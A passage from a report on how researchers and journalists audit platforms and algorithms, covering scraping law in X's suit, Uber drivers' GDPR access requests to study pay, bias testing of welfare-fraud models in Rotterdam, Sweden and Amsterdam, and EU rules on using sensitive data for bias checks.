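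Alsup's reasoning would help a research team that copies public posts, since the platform would lose its main contractual objection and the users who wrote the posts rarely sue. It does not cover claims that scraping harmed the platform's servers. Alsup initially rejected X's claims of server strain for lack of detail, but in November 2024 he let X pursue a more specific version. Judges elsewhere may also disagree with him, because American courts are divided on when copyright law overrides a contract.

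### The same study done three ways

Suppose a university team in California wants to know whether X places abusive replies higher under posts by female members of Congress than under posts by male members. It needs the posts, the replies and the order in which X shows them. Its legal position depends on how it gets to the page:

| Method | What the team would see | Risk under intrusion law | Risk under contract law |
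|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out | Only what X shows every visitor, possibly few replies | Low for open pages | Uncertain, since the team may never have agreed to the terms |
| Logged in with test accounts | Replies in the order X gives invented users | Fairly low until X revokes access, then serious | High, since the team accepted the terms |
| Through a volunteer's account | Replies in the order X gives a real user | Fairly low until X revokes access, then serious | The volunteer breaks the terms, and X may blame the team for it |

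A team that collects data without logging in has the best legal position, because of *hiQ* and the Bright Data rulings. But it may get very little data, because X now shows logged-out visitors only a small part of the site and no personalised content.

A team that uses test accounts on X has agreed to terms that ban scraping and false identities. X can close the accounts. If it sues, Breyer's ruling would limit its damages, though other judges need not follow it. Someone who automates tests of a chatbot that requires an account is in a similar position.

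The intrusion risk rises if X sends the team a letter withdrawing permission to access the site. ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), which supports the Center in the appeal, discusses *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling about a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. Breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself make the access unauthorised, but it became unauthorised once Facebook sent the company a letter expressly withdrawing permission, even though the users had consented. A team that borrows a volunteer's password should therefore stop if it receives such a letter. The groups argue that X never sent one to the Center.

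A volunteer could instead install a browser add-on, as in the NYU study. The team would never enter the account, which makes an intrusion claim harder to bring. But the volunteer would still be breaking X's terms at the team's request. The Center escaped liability for Brandwatch's alleged breach because it had not persuaded Brandwatch to do anything. A team that recruits volunteers could not make that argument, although X would still have to prove recoverable damages.

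The volunteer's account exposes the most bystanders, because it may display posts from protected accounts that the logged-out team could not see. But the legal risk does not always match the privacy risk. Ten test accounts that read only public replies expose nobody's private posts, yet they break the contract more clearly than a logged-out program that copies millions of people's profiles.

### The platforms' case for banning scraping

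Platforms have good reasons to stop most scraping. LinkedIn blocks about 95 million automated attempts a day, a figure from *hiQ* that the US District Court for the Northern District of California repeated in the Center's case. A program can request pages far faster than a person, which slows the site for other users and costs the platform money. In another suit, X accused unknown scrapers of flooding its sign-up page with automated requests. A company receiving so many automated requests cannot easily tell which ones come from a university.

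The privacy argument is strongest when someone collects public data in bulk. A post that is harmless on its own can reveal a great deal when combined with thousands of others. The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute cite *Public by Default*, a 2018 project by Hang Do Thi Duc that scraped payments on Venmo, an American payment app that made transactions public unless users changed a setting. The payments revealed intimate details of people's daily lives. The project exposed a bad privacy setting, but a stalker or an insurer could have used the same method. The three groups also acknowledge that some companies scrape user information to build surveillance software for police forces. Commercial scrapers like these have an incentive to call themselves researchers, and Kogan's university position shows that an academic affiliation is not much of a safeguard.

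These reasons justify limits on volume, protection for private accounts and legal action against people who sell personal profiles, but not a lawsuit over a few thousand public posts by well-known accounts. The three groups suggest that legislators protect sensitive data directly and that platforms make restrictive privacy settings the default, which would guard against all scrapers, including those that ignore the platforms' terms. A court that refused to enforce a scraping ban against public-interest research could still enforce it against data brokers, but it would have to decide which projects count as public-interest research, as the Knight Institute's draft safe harbour tries to do.

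### Evidence that lawsuits deter research

A 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers, which Reuters reported that November, found that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or moved to other platforms. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them over their findings or data. The affected studies included work on child safety and on how X moderates content. Breyer cited the survey in a footnote and wrote that X may have sued the Center partly to dissuade other critics.

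The survey does not show how many studies the lawsuit stopped. X also ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and a team that could no longer afford data would have had to stop anyway. People who had run into trouble with X may have been more likely to answer the survey, and researchers can fear a lawsuit without cancelling a project because of it. AlgorithmWatch's decision to close a working project is better evidence of cause and effect, but it is only one case.

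The cost of defending a suit makes the fear reasonable even for researchers who expect to win. Breyer worried that X wanted to amend its complaint to make the Center spend more time and money on a potentially ruinous case. He dismissed the case within eight months, which is quick for American litigation, but the appeal has prolonged it by more than two years. Lawsuits by people other than platforms can have the same effect. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that a Louisiana suit accusing researchers of helping to censor social media users had already silenced the researchers by the time the judge dismissed it.

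California's law against such suits reduces this cost, but a platform can try to avoid the law by suing in another state or country. The law also does not apply to federal claims, such as those under the intrusion act. Winning in court does not give an investigator any data, either. On the day of the dismissal, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) called for a federal transparency law. The EU already has a transparency law that requires X to give qualifying researchers access to its public data.

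## Uber drivers' use of data protection law to examine pay algorithms

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber have used the GDPR and its British counterpart to investigate how Uber sets their pay, whereas Facebook cited the GDPR to stop AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram. The drivers requested the data Uber held about them and pooled what they received. Uber could not treat this as a breach of its terms of service, because a contract cannot take away the right of access to personal data. But Uber prepared the files, so the drivers depended on what it included.

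### What Articles 15 and 20 require

A driver can make an access request by email without giving a reason, and can authorise someone else to send the request and receive the reply. The company must answer within a month, or within three if the requests are complex or numerous, and normally cannot charge a fee.

Under Article 15, Uber must confirm whether it holds data about the driver and supply a copy. It must also explain why it uses the data, who receives the data, how long Uber keeps them and where it got any data the driver did not supply. If software alone makes decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on the driver, Uber must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

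Article 20 covers less data than Article 15 but makes it easier to analyse. It entitles drivers to receive the data they provided, in a structured, machine-readable format, if the company processes it automatically under a contract or with their consent. European regulators count data that a phone records about its user, such as a driver's route, as provided by the user. They exclude conclusions the company draws, such as a fraud score, so drivers have to request those under Article 15.

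Neither article entitles anyone to the pricing software or to other drivers' records. One driver's file can show that the driver earned little in a particular week, but not whether Uber pays most drivers less than it used to.

### How 258 replies became a data set

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers in Britain and the rest of Europe, gets around this limit by making requests on behalf of many drivers. Each driver signs an affidavit that lets it request and receive their data. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with it for two years on the audit described in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They used replies received between October 2023 and December 2024, which covered 258 British drivers and more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

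Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. The researchers worked out what the columns meant from Uber's guide, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers. They wrote a program to clean and join the tables. This was done on a single laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, and only one senior staff member could use the laptop. Before any data went to the university, a second program deleted names, email addresses and other sensitive details or replaced them with codes. Worker Info Exchange could trace a driver's code back to the person, but the researchers could not.

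Calculating Uber's share of each fare was harder because Uber listed fares in one table and payments to the driver in another, and supplied no trip number to connect them. The team matched them by time instead. If a £64 fare coincided with a £32 payment, Uber had kept 50%. One driver had discovered this same split by asking a passenger what she had paid, which Uber has since forbidden drivers to do.

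The meaning of the fare column also changed. It stopped showing the passenger's price in February 2022 and resumed in February 2023. The team confirmed this with drivers and passengers and excluded that year from its calculations of Uber's share. Anyone relying on the column's name alone would have miscalculated Uber's share for that year.

### Pay and Uber's share after dynamic pricing

Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and it completed the change across the UK by that summer. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports.

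The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways because Uber and the British courts define working time differently. An employment tribunal ruled, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2021, that working time includes all the time a driver is logged in and available for trips. Uber excludes the time drivers spend waiting for a trip.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
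| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They don't deduct what drivers spent on fuel, insurance and maintenance. The surplus is what Uber kept after paying the driver but before its other costs. The surplus figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Pay fell more when the team included waiting time, because drivers were waiting longer. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

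Earlier press reports said that Uber sometimes took 47% of a fare. Uber replied that this was not the case over a whole week and that its share had "remained stable for many years". The mean in the table supports Uber, but it gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. The drivers' records showed Uber taking larger shares of higher fares. On some trips it took over half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

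In December 2024 Uber began showing drivers its average share for each week. These weekly averages would not have revealed the pattern, which is visible only in the figures for each trip.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than among all drivers, but the averages for all drivers in the table above fell by more. The two sets of figures may treat inflation differently.

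The finding that pay became less predictable is weaker. The team trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another year, using a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, while one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. Both should have failed too if dynamic pricing had made drivers' older experience useless. The change in Uber's fare column during 2022 may have contributed to the −54 score.

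### What the volunteers can and cannot represent

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, so the study covers roughly one in 400. The participants all chose to join a scheme run by an organisation that campaigns for drivers, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. Their ages and sexes were similar to those in other sources, although they were somewhat younger. 58% were under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study that an Uber employee co-wrote using the company's records.

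These problems affect some findings more than others. An unhappy driver's records can still show accurately how Uber divided a fare, and it is hard to see how self-selection could explain the finding that Uber takes a bigger share of expensive trips. The typical driver's loss of pay is less certain. The study also cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Uber has the records to settle much of this, and the team has published its code and data so others can check the analysis.

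### The Uber and Ola rulings in Amsterdam

The files showed what Uber paid but not how its software calculated the amount. Drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to get explanations as well as data. Six of them wanted to know how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers in 2023. The court ordered both companies to hand over specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

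Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for a wider dispute about their working conditions. The Amsterdam district court rejected that argument in 2021. The ruling matters to anyone who organises access requests for an audit, because they also want the data for more than checking their own records.

Four other Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that a person had meaningfully reviewed the decision. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. If human review did not have to be meaningful, a company could avoid explaining its automated decisions by having an employee approve each one with a click.

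Uber did not immediately provide the explanations after the drivers won in court. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling on account closures in the case of two drivers.

### Explanations and trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, how it had reached the result, and it replied that its method was a trade secret.

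The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, nor would a description of every computing step. The company could tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

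A company that says disclosure would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make trade secrets an automatic reason to refuse access, as Austrian law generally had.

This gives investigators a way to challenge a refusal, but it does not give them access to the algorithm. The person who made the request receives an explanation of one decision, and the regulator or judge may be the only outsider who sees the rest. Several hundred explanations could reveal which facts are important in a credit model. But the duty clearly applies only to fully automated decisions with serious effects. A company might deny that the price of a single taxi ride has a serious enough effect, though the Amsterdam rulings help drivers argue that pay decisions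 qualify.

### Incomplete replies, bad formats and other people's data

The Oxford researchers warn against starting mass access requests lightly. Getting replies often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and Worker Info Exchange had spent years building the scheme. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine against Uber, partly because it had made access requests needlessly complicated. The form was hard to find in the drivers' app, and Uber's replies were poorly organised. A fine of that size may encourage a large company to improve its form, but investigators still lack the missing files.

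Converting data from a bad format can take up much of a project's time. In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked the public for copies of their reports from Schufa, Germany's main credit agency. Schufa sent the reports on paper, so volunteers had to photograph or scan them before anyone could analyse the scores.

Companies may also withhold material to protect other people, since under Article 15(4) a copy must not harm others' rights and freedoms. This concern is fair in Uber's case, because its trip records could reveal where a passenger lives. It justifies removing names and blurring addresses, but seldom a complete refusal, because auditing pay requires the fare, time and length of the trip but not the passenger's name. In the 2021 Uber case, the district court ordered the company to give drivers their individual ratings in a form that did not identify the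 passengers.

The drivers took a larger privacy risk than the passengers. Some handed over nearly ten years of records about their movements, working hours and income, and had to trust Worker Info Exchange to keep the records safe. They also had to keep working for the company they were investigating. Processing the raw files in the organisation's office reduced the risk of a leak, but it also meant other researchers could not repeat the study without earning drivers' trust in the same way.

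### The Digital Omnibus clause on abusive requests

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a pending package of amendments to the GDPR, would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests. Companies can already refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but they must prove that it is. The proposal would also let them refuse or charge when people abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted by the legal publisher Mondaq.

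Some people abuse the right of access. In *Brillen Rottler*, a case from Germany, a man signed up for an optician's newsletter and sent an access request 13 days later. When the optician refused, he demanded €1,000 in compensation. The optician said the man did this systematically. A small business that receives such a request may find it cheaper to pay than to argue, and the time it takes to reply is wasted.

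The Court of Justice ruled in 2026 that even a first request can be excessive if the company proves that the person made it to manufacture a claim for compensation. This deals with the worst abuse without new legislation. In 2023, the court had ruled in favor of a patient who wanted his dental records because he suspected mistakes in his treatment and was considering a claim. It held that the dentist had to provide the first copy free and could not insist on a reason connected with data protection. An investigator who wants evidence is in much the same position as the patient. In January 2025, in a case about complaints to the Austrian regulator, the court held that a large number of complaints does not by itself prove abuse.

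The Council has proposed narrower wording than the Commission. The last column describes the June 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, not the position that governments adopted in October:

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | Abuse of the right for purposes other than data protection | An abusive intention |
| Proof | A lower standard for "excessive" requests | The company must demonstrate the intention |
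| Broad requests | "Overly broad and undifferentiated" requests count as excessive | Appears to drop this |
| Many similar requests | Excessive use meant only to cause harm is abuse | The same test, and repetition alone is not enough |
| Complaints to regulators | No matching change in the access clause | Similar rules on abuse apply |

The Commission's position on broad requests would threaten the method used in the Uber study even if a company accepted the drivers' motives. Drivers ask for everything because they do not know which tables Uber keeps. If they had to name the columns they wanted, they would probably miss some of the information needed to calculate Uber's share.

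Turki describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to trade unions, that applied the Commission's amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Its researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, concluded that the amendments would have made it harder for workers to win. An employer could refuse a request by saying the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute, and the worker might then need a lawyer just to see the data. EDRi (2026) similarly warns that the clause would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and profiling.

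They may overstate how often courts would uphold a refusal. Mondaq notes that the company would still have to show abuse and calls the practical effect speculative. Drivers who check whether an algorithm has paid them correctly are also checking how a company uses their data, which is a data protection purpose by any reasonable reading. But an unlawful refusal can stop an audit. If Uber had refused 258 requests and each driver had needed a separate ruling, the study would probably not have had enough data.

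Some governments wanted to let companies refuse any request they had "reasonable grounds to believe" was excessive or abusive. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note by the government then chairing the talks, rejected this because it would affect people's rights and did not match the court's latest rulings. But the June draft still includes a vague example of abuse, a request made with the intent "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company facing a lawsuit might say that about any request that could produce evidence against it. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that gathering evidence for a genuine claim, or for research, is not abuse.

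The Commission also wants to make automated decisions easier to justify. Companies may use them where they are necessary for a contract, and under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. That would have made it easier for Uber to argue in the account-closure case that it needed automated fraud checks. The Council's first draft appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi.

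These amendments would affect drivers in Amsterdam, Paris or Lisbon who tried to repeat the Oxford study, but not the British drivers who took part in it, because the UK now sets its own data protection law.

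## Welfare-fraud algorithms and the data needed to measure discrimination

Uber's drivers could investigate the company by pooling their own records, but this would work badly for welfare claimants. To show that an algorithm discriminates, investigators must compare people from different groups, including people it never flagged, who may not know that it scored them. Reporters have therefore requested documents from public bodies under freedom-of-information laws. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a Dutch non-profit newsroom, sent more than 100 such requests across a dozen countries for an investigation of fraud-scoring systems. Rotterdam withheld individual records on privacy grounds, and data protection law kept Amsterdam's records inside the city. A Swedish agency refused for a different reason, saying that fraudsters could exploit the information.

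### Rotterdam's accidental release

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to accept home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

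*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the reporters gained access to this system. They asked Rotterdam for the code, the finished model and its training data. The city supplied the code and documentation and, after months of negotiation, the model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of how often each value occurred in the data. But the file with the charts also contained the individual records behind them.

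The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but each row held so many facts about one welfare recipient that an acquaintance might have recognised the person. Rotterdam therefore had good reason to withhold them. The city said it should not have released the records and asked the reporters to delete them. After taking legal advice, the reporters relied on data protection law's exemption for journalism and kept the records under restricted access until publication. The choice was defensible, but the people in the file had no say in it, and other investigators can't count on a city making the same mistake. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

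The reporters made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. The model put women in the high-risk group 1.25 times as often as men. In a similar test, it put people with poor Dutch in that group about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. Only the tested trait differed between the copies, so the model itself must have caused the gap in results.

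The size of the effect among all recipients is less certain. The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Rotterdam, which had suspended the model in 2021, accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests.

### Why error rates require group labels

The reporters could not tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. If women had broken the rules more often, even an accurate model would have flagged more of them. One way to separate these possibilities is to compare false-positive rates:

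false-positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people who did nothing wrong

Suppose a city scores 2,000 claimants, half of whom belong to an ethnic minority. In each half, 900 people have done nothing wrong:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone, without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who did nothing wrong | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% | 10% |

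Innocent members of the minority are three times as likely to face an investigation. An auditor without data on ethnicity would see only the last column, which would be the same if the model had wrongly flagged 90 people in each group.

Removing ethnicity from the model would not solve the problem. Van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that a postcode or another apparently neutral fact can stand in for ethnicity, and that a developer needs ethnicity data to find out whether it does.

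The calculation also requires knowing who did not commit fraud. Rotterdam refused to disclose which people in the training data it had found to have committed fraud, again citing privacy. That was a reasonable objection to releasing individual records, but it does not justify withholding totals for large groups, such as the number of innocent women the model flagged, because those totals would not identify anyone.

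### Sweden's refusal and a second source

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses machine learning to choose which benefit applicants to investigate. It denied a request for information about these systems in October 2021 and kept refusing for three years. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency argued that disclosure would help fraudsters game the system. To test this secrecy, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency refused, calling them confidential.

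Applicants who knew a model's exact inputs could change their answers to avoid a check, so it is fair to keep those inputs secret. That risk is a poor reason to withhold error rates for men and women or for people born abroad, since applicants cannot change where they were born. The agency declined to explain how such figures would help anyone evade its checks.

A separate supervisory body, the ISF, had examined one of the agency's models in 2018, which scored parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. The ISF concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The reporters and their partner, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, requested the data behind the ISF's report, and the ISF released the same data that the agency had withheld.

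The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The reporters needed the random sample to estimate what share of each demographic group had made no mistakes, including people whom nobody would otherwise have checked. They used these shares to estimate false-positive rates for all 977,730 applicants. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish background.

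By another measure, the model worked better for people with a foreign background, because its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for them as for people with a Swedish background. An agency mainly concerned with catching mistakes can cite this as evidence of fairness, but the false-positive rate matters more to an innocent applicant. The agency also argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But an investigation can itself be intrusive and stressful.

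The ISF had replaced people's identities with codes and supplied five versions of the data, each with a single trait, such as gender or income. The reporters could not combine the versions, so they could not test whether the model especially disadvantaged women with a foreign background. Separating the traits protected applicants, because someone's gender and the result of one check reveal very little about who they are. Sweden is also bound by the GDPR, so the release is good evidence that the regulation does not forbid every disclosure of individual-level data.

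The data was seven years old when the investigation was published in November 2024, but the findings still had consequences. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's data protection authority became involved in June 2025 and that the welfare agency has since stopped using the model.

### Amsterdam ran the tests itself

Amsterdam was far more open. In January 2023, reporters asked for material on a model the city was developing to select welfare applications for investigation, and the city promptly sent its code and documentation. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, not including gender or ethnicity. To check the model independently, the reporters also needed to know how its decisions had turned out, but Lighthouse Reports says European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records.

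The reporters designed tests, and the city ran them on its own systems and returned only totals. These were the numbers of people the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly, broken down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. They covered three sets of data, before and after the city tried to remove the model's bias.

In the original model, the false-positive rate was 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch. Both comparisons can be true because the data labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. The published percentages imply that this share was about 60%, against 47% of Dutch applicants. Those labels came from caseworkers' judgements, so the difference could reflect the applicants' conduct,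 the caseworkers' prejudice or both.

The city gave some training records more weight than others, which removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals. It then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. The city abandoned the pilot that November.

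Running the tests inside the city's systems protected applicants well, because no reporter saw anyone's record, but it also meant the reporters had to trust the city. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the adjusted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Facebook's data release for academics, which omitted half of American users, had already shown how hard it is to notice such problems from totals alone.

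A public auditor with access to the records could reduce this dependence by watching the tests or repeating some of them. The city could keep a fixed copy of the data so that later tests use the same records. Totals for very small groups can still expose individuals, so the city would have to refuse requests for them or, as Facebook did, add noise to the answers.

### Does Article 9 block bias testing?

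EU equality directives protect people against discrimination based on six characteristics. Van Bekkum notes that four of these are also special-category data under Article 9 of the GDPR: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not. Article 9 does not list nationality either, although it can suggest a person's ethnic origin. A welfare agency therefore needs an Article 9 exception to test for ethnic bias, but not to test for gender bias.

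*De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that an organisation that wants to check its system for ethnic bias often does not know people's ethnicity, and that the GDPR in principle forbids it to collect that information. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and someone who depends on an agency for income may not feel free to refuse. Most of the other relevant exceptions need a national or EU law to support them. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of such data to remove bias from AI, and concluded that the GDPR effectively bans this wherever valid consent is impossible.

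That conclusion is persuasive for an agency in most EU countries that tests its own system, but not for all bias testing. Germany's law on scientific research may allow a university team to use ethnicity data without consent, and the journalism exemption may protect a newsroom. British law has an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity. The obstacle is therefore partly that national legislatures have not passed laws the GDPR would permit. But none of these rules requires an agency to collect ethnicity data or share what it has.

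There is also a serious case for keeping the ban. During the Second World War, Dutch population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. A welfare agency with a file on every claimant's ethnicity could use it to discriminate deliberately, and a thief or a future government could misuse it too. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* argues that researchers need sensitive data to study fairness, but adds that privacy-preserving ways to analyse bias exist and need more research.

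### The AI Act's exception and its 2026 amendment

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A provider is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and essential public services. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that the provision gives providers a right as well as burdens, which discussions of the act often overlook.

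The provider could use the data only if strictly necessary, and had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. It also had to keep the data secure, give no other party access, document its reasons and delete the data once it had corrected the bias.

Van Bekkum found several gaps in this exception. It did not cover an agency that bought its system (a "deployer" in the act). It concerned bias in the data sets used for development, but some bias appears only once people start using a system, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot. It also left out systems that are not high-risk, such as dating apps, although the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told one, Breeze, that it could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination.

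*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July 2026, closes many of these gaps. It moves the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The exception does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias, but for them it no longer depends on the rules about development data, so an agency can also look for bias that arises in use.

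The Commission had proposed a looser test for the newly covered organisations, allowing processing that was merely "necessary", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In January 2026, Mondaq reports, the EU's data protection authorities listed the use of sensitive data among their main concerns about the package. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored the requirement of strict necessity.

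Outside investigators gain little directly, because they do not develop the systems they test and are unlikely to count as deployers. The definition of a deployer, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone "using an AI system under its authority" for professional purposes. A newsroom that runs a copy of a city's model on its own computer might claim to fit this definition, but Article 4a is meant for organisations that can correct the bias they find, which a newsroom cannot do. The ban on access by other parties also appears to stop an agency from relying on Article 4a to give outsiders the sensitive records.

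The amendment could still help outside investigators indirectly. An agency may now collect ethnicity data to test its system, and it could run an investigator's test on that data and publish the totals, as Amsterdam did with citizenship. The investigator would have to request the test before the agency deletes the data, which it must do once it has corrected the bias.

### Proxies for group membership

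Investigators who cannot obtain ethnicity data can use a proxy. In Rotterdam, the reporters used Dutch language skills, so nobody had to ask recipients about their origins. The proxy was imperfect because some migrants speak good Dutch and, as the city pointed out, some residents born in the Netherlands have poor literacy.

Such errors usually make discrimination look smaller than it is. If a proxy in the invented city put 80% of each group in the right category, and its mistakes were unrelated to whom the model flags, the "majority" category would contain 720 innocent members of the majority and 180 of the minority. The model would wrongly flag 36 of the 720 and 27 of the 180, so the measured rate for the majority would be 7% instead of 5%. The rate for the minority would be 13% instead of 15%, and the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to six.

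A proxy for ethnicity can also exaggerate the measured gap between ethnic groups if the model uses that proxy as an input. Rotterdam's model scored people partly on their language skills, so comparing people with good and poor language skills measures the effect of language more reliably than the effect of ethnicity. The comparison was still useful because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin. Proxies also carry a privacy risk, since even guesses about ethnicity may count as special-category data.

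### Statistical agencies as intermediaries

A national statistics office may already hold the information that an auditor lacks. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO chose which students to check for improper grants using a simple formula that gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. The non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit examined the formula with DUO's cooperation, and Statistics Netherlands supplied aggregate data on the students' countries of birth and origin.

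These totals showed that the formula disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. The problem had gone unnoticed for more than ten years and affected over 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The auditors had found ethnic disparities without learning any student's background. Article 4a might not have helped DUO detect these disparities, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system seems to exclude most simple rule-based software.

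Holstege and colleagues then tested whether they could have found the problem without the official totals. Their program repeatedly divided students into clusters with similar characteristics to find those that the formula rated high-risk unusually often, then checked the result on students it had set aside. The cluster with the most bias contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the group that the official totals had identified. This method needs no sensitive data, but it cannot show which ethnic group a cluster represents. Without the totals, the auditors could only have guessed that the cluster was linked to migration background.

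Using a statistics office also introduces errors. Official categories based on birthplace do not measure ethnicity exactly, so someone whose grandparents migrated may count as Dutch. Van Bekkum explains that an auditor cannot rely on published postcode figures either, because they describe everyone in a neighbourhood, who may differ from the students with grants. The office has to prepare totals for the people the algorithm scored, which requires the agency's cooperation. DUO cooperated, but an agency as secretive as Sweden's could refuse.

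## The EU's fine on X for restricting researchers' use of public data

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give qualifying researchers data that is already public on their sites. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act, partly for obstructing researchers. X said it had been protecting its users' privacy, but it was selling the same data.

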